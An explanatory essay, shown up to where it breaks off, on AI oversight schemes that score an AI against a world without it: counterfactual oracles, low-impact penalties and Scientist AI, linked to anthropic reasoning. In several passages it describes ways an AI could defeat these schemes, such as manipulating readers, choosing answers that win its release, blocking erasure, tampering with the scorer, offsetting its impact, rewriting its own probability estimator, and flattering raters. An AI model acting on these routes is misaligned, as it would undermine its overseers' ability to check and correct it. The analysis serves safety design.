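# Self-locating uncertainty in oversight schemes that imagine the AI absent

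## Why an overseer would imagine the AI absent, and why the AI's own existence gets in the way

Under some AI safety proposals, an overseer judges an AI system against a world where it had no effect, because nobody switched it on or nobody read its answer. The purpose is to stop a capable system from benefiting from its influence over the people around it. But an AI that works out what would have happened without it also knows that it is running. How to reason from one's own existence and place in the world is an older question in philosophy, and philosophers disagree about the answer.

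### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists noticed this practical problem long before anyone built an AI. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, held that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the activity it forecast, and so make itself wrong. Machine-learning researchers now call a prediction *performative* when making it changes the thing it predicts. Such a prediction can also make itself come true. A trusted forecast that shares will rise brings in buyers who push the price up, whereas a forecast of a traffic jam prevents the jam by sending drivers down other roads.

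*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a toy example of a forecast made by an oracle, which in this literature means an AI that only answers questions. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if no forecast appears. If investors and customers read a forecast, the profit will instead be 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of the forecast. A forecast of 6 then produces a profit of 4.2 plus 3.6, or 7.8, so the forecast is wrong because people believed it. A forecast of 10.5 would still be right after publication, since 4.2 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't calculate this figure, but it follows from their rule. The right forecast therefore changes from 6 to 10.5 if people will read it.

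Economists proved in 1954 that a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly mild conditions, mainly that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Perdomo, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), shows that such forecasts can also be found efficiently, but warns that they are not always desirable. One reason for caution is that there may be several of them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also see the answer. If the oracle announces 10 percent, money and effort dry up, and her chance of success becomes 10 percent. If it announces 90 percent, her chance becomes 90 percent. An answer of 80 percent would also be self-consistent, though precariously. Since all three answers would be accurate, the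 choice among them, which affects the founder's future, has to be made on other grounds.

That leftover choice creates the safety worry. Scoring an oracle on accuracy favours answers that make the world easier to predict, whatever else those answers do. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, point out that the most predictable worlds may be ones with no living people in them. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worse case, in which the oracle is so capable that at least one of its possible answers would get its keepers to release it, and its reward is highest if they do. Such an oracle gives that answer. They chose this pessimistic assumption on the reasoning that a design that works under it will also work in easier cases, so it is not evidence that real systems behave this way.

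When people grade the AI directly, the problem arises without any such assumption. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, raters score outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, observe that this rewards an output for its effect on the rater, which may not match whether the output is true. One example they give of misalignment in current systems is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and confirm what they already think.

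### Judging the AI by a world it did not touch

Otherwise different proposals share one remedy. The designers pick an event that would have cut off the AI's influence (the *absence condition*), predict the state of the world if that event occurred (the *baseline*), and use the baseline as the standard. For an oracle, the absence condition can be that nobody reads the answer. The baseline for the toy company is then a profit of 6, and an oracle whose reward depends only on how close its answer is to 6 gains no reward by stirring up investors. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al., 2019) explains that the incentive to influence the actual state of the world disappears because that state no longer affects the reward.

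For an AI that acts, the natural way to imagine it absent is to suppose that nobody ever managed to turn it on. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use this baseline and penalise the AI according to how much the world differs from how it would have been without the AI. An AI tasked with filtering spam should then do so while leaving the rest of the world roughly as it would have been, whereas an unrestrained AI might find that shutting down the internet stops spam more effectively.

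Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because that premise is false as soon as somebody asks. The founder wanted to know her own chances, but she gets the chances of a founder who never consulted an oracle. The objection is fair in her case, but much weaker when the user wants a warning. People who ask an oracle about future dangers hope that the answer will prove false because they acted on it, as Holtman notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). The objection hardly applies to the penalty on impact, since a measure of what the AI changed has to start from what would have happened otherwise.

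Other proposals try to make an AI indifferent to its own influence without imagining it absent. Heitzig would have the oracle report a whole set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, so that the oracle has nothing to choose. Bengio and colleagues would build a predictor whose training does not depend on the consequences of its own answers, and would let it forecast those consequences openly. A flaw in absence conditions would therefore not necessarily be a flaw in these proposals.

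The *Evaluator* is whoever or whatever computes the baseline. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the AI itself estimates how much its presence alters the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle also computes its own baseline, because its answer is its estimate of what happens if nobody reads that answer. A separate system could do this instead, like the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' design, which estimates how much an output would raise the odds of harm compared with withholding it. A person could also do it, much as an analyst estimates what a firm would have earned without its advertising campaign. The person is slower and knows less, but she existed before the AI did and can imagine its absence without imagining her own.

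Whoever the Evaluator is, the calculation uses conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, and the train runs late on 12 of those rainy days, the probability of a late train given rain is 12 out of 30, or 40 percent. A baseline consists of probabilities like this one, with the absence condition in place of rain.

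### One observer or two

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes someone who can draw a complete map of the world but cannot place the "you are here" arrow on it. It also retells the philosopher David Lewis's example of two gods who know every fact about their world. They know that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. If an AI model runs as ten thousand identical copies, each copy could be in much the same position, with a complete description of the data centre but no idea which copy it is.

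This kind of ignorance affects beliefs about the rest of the world when the number of observers depends on what the world is like. In one thought experiment, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates one observer, alone in a closed room. On tails, it creates two, in separate and identical rooms. You know this, and you find that you exist and are in a room. How confident should you be that the coin landed tails?

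One answer is 1/2. It follows from the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in some reference class, here everyone the machine creates. Because you are drawn only from actual observers, each possible world keeps the probability an outsider would give it, so heads and tails stay at 1/2 each. You then ask who you are within each world. If the coin landed heads, you are the only observer, and if it landed tails, you are equally likely to be either of the two, so each of those two possibilities gets 1/4. Somebody was going to wake up in a room however the coin fell, so under SSA your waking up in one is no evidence about the coin.

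The other answer, 2/3, follows from the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), under which you weight each possible world in proportion to how many observers in your situation it contains. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) sets out this reasoning alongside that for SSA. Three possible observers fit your evidence: the one on heads and the two on tails. The coin is fair and the three situations feel exactly alike, so each gets 1/3. Two of the three are in the tails world, so tails gets 2/3.

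Both answers have awkward consequences. Suppose you discover that yours is the first room, the one that the machine fills whether the coin lands heads or tails. Under SSA, you rule out being the second tails observer and compare what remains, 1/2 for heads against 1/4 for tails, so your confidence in tails drops to 1/3. You now believe that a fair coin probably landed heads, just because of your room number. Under SIA, you compare 1/3 with 1/3, and your confidence in tails returns to 1/2. That is a sensible result, but before you learned your room number, you believed that a fair coin probably landed tails, just because you exist. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's (2002) book on the subject, tells the story with heads and tails swapped and with beard colours in place of room numbers. Bostrom adopts SSA as his working assumption and finds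 SIA implausible. Many others prefer SIA.

The standard form of the dispute is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if tails, and after each waking a drug makes her forget it. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe the coin landed heads?

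Elga argues for 1/3 in two steps. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it Monday rather than Tuesday, so those two wakings are equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the researchers need the result only to decide about Tuesday and might not have tossed the fair coin yet. So the Monday wakings with heads and with tails are also equally probable, and each of the three wakings has a probability of 1/3. Lewis argued for 1/2 in a 2001 reply. Beauty knew all along that she would wake, he reasoned, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. He accepted that she should then raise her confidence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. Elga agrees that waking gives her no new information, but he thinks her belief should change anyway, because her place in time has become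 relevant to the coin in a way it was not before she fell asleep.

Repeating the experiment does not settle the disagreement because, as Armstrong notes, the tally depends on what one counts. The frequencies support 1/3 for heads if Beauty wants to be right in as many wakings as possible, and 1/2 if she wants to be right in as many tosses as possible. The debate continues. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), who are interested in how common life is in the universe, criticise SIA for favouring heavily populated universes and SSA for depending on the choice of reference class, and they propose their own framework.

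### An AI that reasons about a world without itself

Few texts discuss oversight schemes and self-locating belief together, although Armstrong has written on both, so we have to connect them through simple cases like the coin. In the case above, every possible world contained at least one observer. Suppose the machine instead creates nobody on heads and one observer on tails. If you find yourself in a room, the coin landed tails. SSA and SIA agree on this because the heads world contains no observers.

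Now suppose an AI takes your place, and heads means "nobody switched the AI on". The AI has to describe the heads world, but it starts with evidence that it is running, which no one in that world could have. A human Evaluator doesn't have this problem, because people exist in both worlds. The condition that nobody read the answer also causes less trouble, because the oracle still runs in that world and only its readers are missing.

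Designers might hope to keep the AI from knowing that it exists. Rubi and Johannes would prefer such an oracle for safety, since a system that does not know it can affect the world has no reason to try, but they doubt that anyone can build one reliably. Designers would have to find and remove the model's representation of itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could never infer its own existence. Even a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough of a clue.

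If the AI does know that it is running, three questions arise for any scheme that relies on an absence condition.

Conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition. An AI that is certain it is running assigns zero probability to "nobody switched me on", so conditioning on it is undefined, just as there is no proportion of trains that run late on rainy days in a place where it never rains. Armstrong and Levinstein guard against this by supposing a tiny chance that the switch-on signal fails. It is unclear whether that prior chance helps an AI that already knows the signal worked.

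The choice between SSA and SIA matters to designers because it could change the baseline against which an AI's conduct is judged. Suppose an AI infers from its own existence that its makers are probably the sort who run many copies. That belief also applies to the imagined world without the AI, because the makers exist there too. Two systems with the same data but different principles might then compare the same conduct with different baselines, and one might pass where the other fails.

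Under SIA, a world counts for more if it contains more observers in the AI's situation. That number is much easier to change for software than for human beings, because anyone with enough computers can run extra copies of an AI, or run simulations that the AI could not tell apart from its real circumstances. If a baseline depends on the number of such observers, then whoever controls that number, whether an outsider or the AI under oversight, has some control over the baseline.

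## Two designs: an AI never switched on, and an answer nobody reads

### The low-impact penalty

An AI whose only goal is to cure a patient's cancer could achieve it by killing every cell in her body. The usual remedy is to add conditions to the goal, but the list of conditions gets longer as the AI gets more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein, who wrote their paper in 2015 and posted it in 2017, left the goal crude and instead limited how much the AI may change the world in pursuing it. Their AI maximises

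*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* scores the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and the number *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. The designers cap *u* at a level that the AI can approach without much difficulty, and they leave *R* uncapped. Otherwise a big enough gain on the task could pay for any amount of disruption. If *u* runs from 0 to 1 and *μ* is 10, for example, any impact above 0.1 leaves the AI worse off than if it had done nothing at all.

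The baseline is the world in which the AI never turns on, so that must have some chance of happening. Armstrong and Levinstein send the switch-on signal down a wire that runs through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write *X* for the event that the signal gets through and ¬*X* ("not *X*") for the event that it doesn't. The designers want *X* to be almost certain, since they built the AI to use it. They can make ¬*X* as improbable as they like, because a conditional probability does not depend on how probable its condition is. For example, trains can run late on 40 percent of rainy days however rarely it rains. But very rare conditions have dangers of their own.

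This baseline has two complications. Engineers who press the switch and see nothing happen will probably press it again, so a world in which the gas blocks the signal may soon contain the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this and point to separate methods for making the AI disregard later attempts. A blocked signal is also evidence about other things, such as whether the engineers were careless. The baseline world might therefore contain slightly worse engineers than the real one, for reasons unrelated to the AI's behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a causal supposition, which covers only what would follow from blocking the signal, might work better, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity.

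This design would also keep the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody can see whether it is running. Otherwise, news of a working AI could itself change the world, and the AI would then be penalized merely for existing.

We can't measure the AI's effect by checking whether each completely described world is equally probable given *X* and given ¬*X*, because a complete description includes whether the AI is running. Any world with a running AI has probability zero given ¬*X*, and any world without one has probability zero given *X*. No world is possible under both conditions, so even a harmless AI would seem to have changed everything. For the same reason, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is infinite.

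Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is to describe worlds more coarsely. They choose a long list of variables that do not mention the AI, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these variables have the same values in both. Writing *V* for one such combination of values, both P(*V*|*X*) and P(*V*|¬*X*) can now be above zero, and the penalty is the largest difference between them:

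*R* = max |P(*V*|*X*) − P(*V*|¬*X*)|

The list can include a whole country's electricity use, if the AI's share would be too small to distinguish from normal variation, but not the AI's own use. Nobody has to measure these variables, because the AI only estimates how probable their values are. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or even billions of variables, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some.

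An invented example with one variable shows how the formula works. Without the AI, the stock exchange has a 52 percent chance of closing up, a 47 percent chance of closing down and a 1 percent chance of not opening. A modest spam filter changes these chances to 52.5, 46.5 and 1 percent, so *R* is 0.005. An AI that shuts down the internet changes them to 1, 1 and 98 percent, so *R* is 0.97. With *μ* at 10, the modest filter loses 0.05 points and the drastic AI loses 9.7, far more than it could gain by filtering spam.

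Because the formula compares probabilities, it does not count accidents that nobody could foresee against the AI. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which changes her vote, and her vote decides an election. If the AI could not have predicted this large effect, each candidate's chance of winning was about the same with the AI as without it.

Taken literally, however, the formula gets weaker as the list of variables gets longer. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million possible combinations. If all of them are equally likely without the AI, and the AI makes one variable certain, say by shutting down the internet when there had been an even chance of it staying up, half the combinations double in probability and the other half drop to zero. No single combination's probability changes by more than about one in a million, so *R* is almost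 zero. *R* is large if the AI forces the whole world into one particular state, because that combination's probability jumps from almost 0 to almost 1. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) restates the measure using the expected size of the largest gap in any single variable, which would register the loss of the internet.

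Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures depends on whether someone decades later could work out that the AI had ever run. If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little lasting impact. The measure's formula compares P(*g*|*X*,*b*) with P(*g*|¬*X*,*b*), where *g* is an event in the later world and *b* is information about the world before the AI is switched on. *Background facts* are those settled before the switch-on, such as who built the AI and how many machines they bought. A baseline can hold these facts fixed, as this formula does for whatever *b* contains, or average over the possibilities.

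Naiff and Goel describe a different problem, which they call offsetting. Suppose the AI has already done something with a large impact, such as installing heating throughout a village. The baseline village has no heating, so the AI can reduce its penalty by removing it, even if people have since sold their stoves. Other baselines have their own faults. If the baseline is the world as it was at switch-on, the AI has reason to undo changes that other people make. If it is a world in which the AI stops acting from now on, the baseline for a self-driving car halfway round a bend is a crash.

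A helpful message from such an AI would be a sign that it was running, which raises the question of how the AI could be of any use. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the message out of the penalty. If the AI stays off, a backup system sends a random message, which has some chance of matching the one the AI would have sent. The penalty then compares worlds in which people received the same message, so it discourages the AI from acting except through the message, but it doesn't make the message safe. In another variant, two AIs each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid, each acting as if the other were off.

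### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke begin with an oracle whose operators shut it down as soon as it has written an answer, before anyone reads the answer. The oracle is safe because it cannot gain anything by manipulating its readers, but useless because it has no incentive to be right.

Their counterfactual oracle does have a reason to be right. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure event* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero, its operators shut it down, and only then do people read the answer. If *F* is the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward is

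*I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*,*o*)

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the erasure event *E* happens and 0 if it does not. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a way of scoring forecasts under which the best answer is the forecaster's true expectation. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)².

The best answer follows in a few steps. Episodes in which people read the answer contribute nothing, so the expected reward is the probability of erasure multiplied by the expected score when erasure happens:

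P(*E*) × E[*S*(*F*,*o*)|*E*]

The oracle has no influence over P(*E*), so its best answer is the one with the highest expected score given *E*. With squared error, that score is

−Var(*F*|*E*) − (E(*F*|*E*) − *o*)²

where Var(*F*|*E*) is the variance, a measure of how unpredictable *F* is when nobody reads the answer. Since nobody reads it, *o* can change neither the variance nor the expectation E(*F*|*E*). All the oracle can do is make the second term zero, by setting *o* equal to E(*F*|*E*).

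Suppose a company will make either 4 or 8, with equal probability, if nobody sees a forecast. An answer of 6 is off by 2 either way, so its expected score is −4. An answer of 7 is off by 3 or by 1, so its expected score is −5. If erasure happens once in a hundred questions, these scores become −0.04 and −0.05, and 6 is still the better answer. If the oracle also earned a score when people read the answer, both the variance and the expectation could depend on *o*, and the oracle might do better with an answer that made the company easier to predict.

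The derivation assumes that the oracle cannot influence the random draw. A hidden answer is scored by squared error, so its score is never positive, whereas an answer that people read always scores zero. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore do best to prevent erasure. A fixed bonus for hidden answers could reverse this incentive, but the draw would still have to be out of the oracle's reach. The oracle must also be unable to tamper with the scoring system.

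These requirements limit what people can usefully ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment even when erasure hides the oracle's answer, or the automatic system will have no result to score the answer against. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then be predicting a world that the second had influenced.

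Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme on 26 fictional companies, numbered 1 to 26. If nobody sees the forecast, company *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so company 1 makes 25 and company 26 makes nothing. If people see it, the profit changes by the same 70-and-60-percent rule as for the toy company. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It learned only from the episodes in which erasure hid its forecast. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in the ones where people saw the forecast.

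Under the rule, a fully trained oracle's forecast is still too low by 30 percent of the hidden profit once people have read it. The forecast of 6 for the toy company, number 20, is 1.8 too low. The shortfall is 7.5 for company 1 and zero for company 26. If users ask about every company equally often, the mean squared error on forecasts that people see should settle at about 19.

If the network had learned from those forecasts instead, it would have raised its forecast towards 7.8 after announcing 6 and observing 7.8. An announcement of 7.8 produces a profit of 8.88, and an announcement of 8.88 produces about 9.53. Each round closes 40 percent of the remaining gap to the self-consistent forecast of 10.5. In Heitzig's example of the startup founder, the same process could end at a 10 percent chance of success if the first forecast was below 80 percent, or a 90 percent chance if it was above.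 Erasure prevents this drift because the training data contain no reactions to the forecasts.

The experiment confirms that the training signal works as the derivation predicts. It doesn't test whether a capable AI would refrain from manipulating people, because a network this small had no means of manipulating anyone.

### Asking a person now and then

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, proposed a similar arrangement for supervising an AI that acts, such as one that trades assets. People are too slow and expensive to approve every trade. In his scheme, which he calls a human in the counterfactual loop, the system tosses a biased coin whenever it needs a person's judgement. If the coin lands heads, which might happen once in 100,000 decisions, the system consults a person. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if it landed heads, and treats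 that prediction as the person's verdict. A system that made ten million decisions a day would need about a hundred human judgements.

The prediction is conditional on the coin landing heads. If the system cannot foresee the toss, it has to treat every decision as one a person might review. The imagined world here contains an extra person, while in the oracle's imagined world nobody reads the answer. In both cases the AI is running, and a random event determines whether anyone checks its work.

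Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that these schemes are close to ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, a system produces an output, and training adjusts the system to bring that output closer to a correct answer, called a label. Armstrong's "erasure" means that the current episode has become a training example. The ingredients Wei Dai lists are supervised training, labels produced without influence from the oracle's answer, learning that never stops, and random selection of the episodes to learn from.

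Training episodes are selected at random after the system has answered. If the system cannot tell in advance which episodes will count, its training episodes are a fair sample of all its episodes, so it can behave well in training and badly elsewhere only by chance. Random selection also makes learning slow. If erasure happens once in a hundred questions, collecting 500 training examples takes about 50,000 questions.

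Wei Dai treats Christiano's scheme as the same method applied to imitating a person, but that holds only if the label is independent of the system's prediction. Christiano allows the person to give a verdict long after the decision. By then the person may have seen how the trade turned out, and the prediction helped decide whether the trade took place. The verdict would then partly reflect the prediction's effects, which is the problem erasure was meant to prevent. The operators could avoid this by showing the person only the information the system had beforehand.

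Wei Dai also had to retract the original post's claim that an oracle could not cheat if its answer went only to a secure program that measured the distance between the answer and the label. A commenter objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which the oracle might find a way to influence. An oracle that aims for a small true error and one that aims for a small recorded error behave identically in training until one of them finds a way to tamper with the record. Even the first kind could reduce its true error by changing the label. Wei Dai concluded that the designers need a system that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence over the label, and that this is a rather unnatural thing for training to produce. Working out mathematically which answer the reward favours doesn't guarantee that training will produce a system that aims only for that reward.

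### What newer predictors condition on

Some recent designs keep the condition that nobody reads the answer but drop the random erasures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an early version of Scientist AI, a proposed system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. A user can ask how likely an event is, supposing that the system's answer has no influence on the world, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. This is Armstrong and O'Rourke's absence condition, but it is now part of the question rather than the training process. The system learns from a fixed dataset and uses its general understanding of causes to work out what would follow from the supposition.

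That removes the need to wait for erasures, and users can ask about things that no automatic system could score. But the procedure doesn't regularly test the answers against cases in which somebody actually deleted them. The paper also warns about suppositions that contradict the system's data. These have probability zero, so any answer would satisfy the training objective, and a system with a hidden goal could exploit that freedom. The paper's remedies include keeping questions consistent with the data and, where possible, not mentioning the AI in them.

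The 2026 version of Scientist AI, from Bengio and colleagues, allows for people reading its answer. Its predictor starts from a broad prior probability distribution and conditions it on a fixed dataset, in which each record states either an established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or that somebody said something. It treats its own released answer as an *intervention*, meaning something set from outside. If you see a barometer's needle drop, you should expect rain, but if you push the needle down yourself, you learn nothing about the weather. Similarly, the predictor can predict what will happen if people read "10 percent" without treating that answer as evidence about how the world already was.

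The surrounding software then searches for an answer that would still be the predictor's estimate after people had read it. For the company with a hidden profit of 6, this rule gives 10.5, while the counterfactual oracle gives 6. If several answers qualify, the software chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. If none qualifies, it can release the answer that comes closest.

Bengio and colleagues also make precise their requirement that training must not depend on the consequences of the predictor's answers. Training may not favour one future over another that was equally likely beforehand. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line. Within limits, whatever chance the predictor gives for a step to the right becomes the true chance, so a predictor with a goal could steer the marker. The requirement means that the predictor must give mirror-image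 forecasts in mirror-image situations. If it gives a 60 percent chance of moving right at +3, it must give a 60 percent chance of moving left at −3, so it cannot pull the marker towards +5 from both positions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still pull the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

Their guardrail still has something like an absence condition, since it compares against a case where the answer is withheld. The predictor runs whether or not the software releases its answer.

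Heitzig's oracle, which reports a set of values, also needs a forecast of what happens if it gives no answer. Under certain conditions, the set is the range from that no-answer forecast to the self-fulfilling value reached by starting there and repeatedly updating. The main condition is that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the single figures in it. For the company that would make 6 without a forecast, the range would run from 6 to 10.5. One end of Heitzig's range is therefore the counterfactual oracle's answer, even though he objects to asking what happens if nobody reads the answer.

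Another approach is to make forecasts conditional on what people do in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from the Covid pandemic. Suppose officials impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Then no single forecast can be correct, since a high one leads to distancing and a low one leads to an outbreak. But a pair of conditional forecasts can be correct: a large outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. This works because the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' action. Hudson notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), however, that a predictor could still misreport what would follow from one action in order to steer people towards another. Hudson proposes making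 predictors compete, so that one gains only what another loses.

These newer designs imagine that nobody reads the AI's answer, that it gives no answer, that it gives a particular answer, or that people respond in a particular way. None of them conditions on the AI never having run.

### An absent AI and an unread one

Suppose people put a million questions to a counterfactual oracle, and a random draw selects one answer in a hundred to be erased before anyone reads it. About 10,000 answers go unread. In each of those cases, the oracle received a question, knew that it was running and worked out a reply, just as it did in the other 990,000. If the draw comes after the reply, the oracle can't tell while answering which kind of case it is in. All its evidence, including its own existence, fits the imagined world in which nobody reads the answer, and there is a one in a hundred chance that this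 is the actual world.

Suppose engineers try to switch on a low-impact AI a million times, and the gas blocks the signal once. An AI runs and estimates its own impact in every case except the blocked one, which supplies the baseline. So a low-impact AI, unlike the oracle, never does its calculation in the world it has to imagine. Armstrong and Levinstein define the baseline using a prior probability distribution that gives ¬*X* one chance in a million, although the AI that has to use this distribution already knows that the signal got through.

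## Whether an AI that knows it is running can condition on not running

Suppose the low-impact AI ignored the prior distribution and worked out its baseline from what it believes now. A short argument explains why that would fail:

1. The AI runs only if the switch-on signal gets through (*X*).
2. The AI's evidence entails that it is running.
3. The AI's degrees of belief should reflect all its evidence.
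4. So its degree of belief in ¬*X* is zero, and the ratio P(*V* and ¬*X*)/P(¬*X*), which should give the baseline chance of *V*, is zero divided by zero.

Armstrong and Levinstein don't discuss this argument, but philosophers have debated the ideas behind it for decades, mostly when discussing what probability means and why the universe can support life.

### Where the argument could fail

Perhaps the AI could run without the signal. A second press of the switch might have started it, or somebody may have run the same program last week as a test. An AI that gives these possibilities some probability isn't certain of *X*, so the ratio is defined. But the ratio is no use as a baseline, because it describes worlds in which the AI is running anyway.

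Some philosophers hold that a rational reasoner never gives probability zero to anything logically possible. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, points out that this rule conflicts with the usual account of learning, in which a reasoner who learns a fact gives it probability 1 from then on. The rule wouldn't help the AI much anyway. If the AI gives a one-in-a-billion probability to *X* being false, that probability covers worlds in which it runs in some other way or is badly mistaken about its own condition.

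An AI could also know that it is running without knowing that a signal passed down a particular wire, because it might not know that it is the AI at the end of that wire. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) makes a similar point about people. Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if a volcano had wiped out life there. Before he looks at any evidence, he still can't know that no volcano did so, because for all he knows he might be a Martian. However, an AI that has read its own technical documents will soon learn which wire it is connected to.

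The P in the penalty formula could stand for an old probability distribution, from before the AI had evidence that it was running, rather than for what the AI believes now. The AI's current beliefs could then still reflect all the evidence, a requirement that is hard to reject. An accountant who knows this year's profit can still work out what last year's forecast implied about it, and the AI might use an old distribution in the same way.

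### An Evaluator who does not know whether the AI is running

Designers could give the calculation to a person, who exists whether or not the signal gets through. But if she watches the AI start up, she also becomes certain of *X*, and her ratio is also zero divided by zero. Unlike the AI, she had beliefs before the switch-on, which she can write down, and her colleagues can keep her from finding out what happened.

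Armstrong and Levinstein's sealed box would keep a person outside it from knowing whether the AI is on, although they propose it for a different reason. She can go on giving ¬*X* a probability of one in a million, and she can keep up with the news as long as nothing she reads reveals whether the AI is on.

Useful work by the AI would reveal that it is running. Armstrong and Levinstein consider replacing the random backup message with a sensible one, sent by a chatbot or even a human in the box if the AI stays off. A sensible message would then no longer show that the AI is on, but the penalty would give the AI a reason to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more. To avoid this, they compare worlds that share a good result instead of a message. In one version, the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and if the AI is off, a random draw picks the stock. A year later, the operators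 announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. Without the AI, the chance that they announce a win is one in a thousand.

An Evaluator who hears the announcement should become more confident that the AI was on. If a working AI always picks the winner, her probability for ¬*X* falls from one in a million to about one in a billion. That is still above zero, so she can still use her baseline after one success. Each further success divides the probability by another thousand, and the arrangement no longer works if anything lets her see the AI directly.

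### Probabilities fixed before the switch-on

Armstrong and Levinstein define their baseline with a prior distribution, which avoids the division by zero that would occur if an AI certain it is running conditioned on not running. Philosophers would call this prior an *ur-prior* if it has not been updated on the reasoner's own existence. The AI can calculate with it while knowing that it is running, just as an accountant can calculate with an old forecast.

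The drawback is that the distribution leaves out whatever the AI learns later. Suppose the ur-prior gives the stock exchange a 1 percent chance of not opening tomorrow. After being switched on, the AI reads that the exchange will close for a day of mourning. If the AI uses this news to predict the actual world but not the baseline, the two predictions differ by 99 percentage points. With *μ* at 10, the AI receives a penalty of 9.9 for a closure it did not cause.

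Ignoring the news on both sides removes that false alarm but allows a worse mistake. A spam filter might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw that would let it shut down the internet, and plan to do so if it finds the flaw. In the earlier example, a shutdown raised the exchange's chance of staying closed by 97 percentage points. Judged from the ur-prior, the plan raises it by only about 0.1 of a point, because the filter will probably never find the flaw. The penalty is then about 0.01. If the filter does find the flaw and counts its gain at full value, an improvement of 0.2 in its task score easily outweighs that penalty.

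Calculating the task score from the same ur-prior would restore the balance, since the gain would also shrink by a factor of a thousand. The AI would then have to choose a complete plan as if it had learned nothing yet, and stick to it afterwards. This is a coherent way to make decisions, but it requires much more than using an old distribution in the penalty formula.

Designers could instead condition both probabilities on the news, comparing P(*V*|*X*, news) with P(*V*|¬*X*, news). This works for the day of mourning, which the authorities would have announced with or without the AI, but not for an email addressed to the AI, which nobody would have sent if the AI had never run.

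The AI must also keep using the old distribution. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates the penalty with its own machinery for estimating probabilities, and they ask what happens if it modifies that machinery. They want an abstract definition of the estimator, because if the definition is effectively "the output of that box over there", the AI has a reason to change the box. An ur-prior makes this harder, because it has to stay fixed while everything else in the AI should change as it learns.

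### Forgetting that one exists

If nobody stored an ur-prior, the AI would have to reconstruct one by removing from its present beliefs the belief that it is running. Philosophers of science face a similar task, which they call the *problem of old evidence*. When Einstein proposed general relativity, astronomers already knew how much Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts with each orbit. Physicists took this shift as support for the theory. But under the usual rule, evidence supports a theory only if it raises the theory's probability, and a fact that already has probability 1 can't do that.

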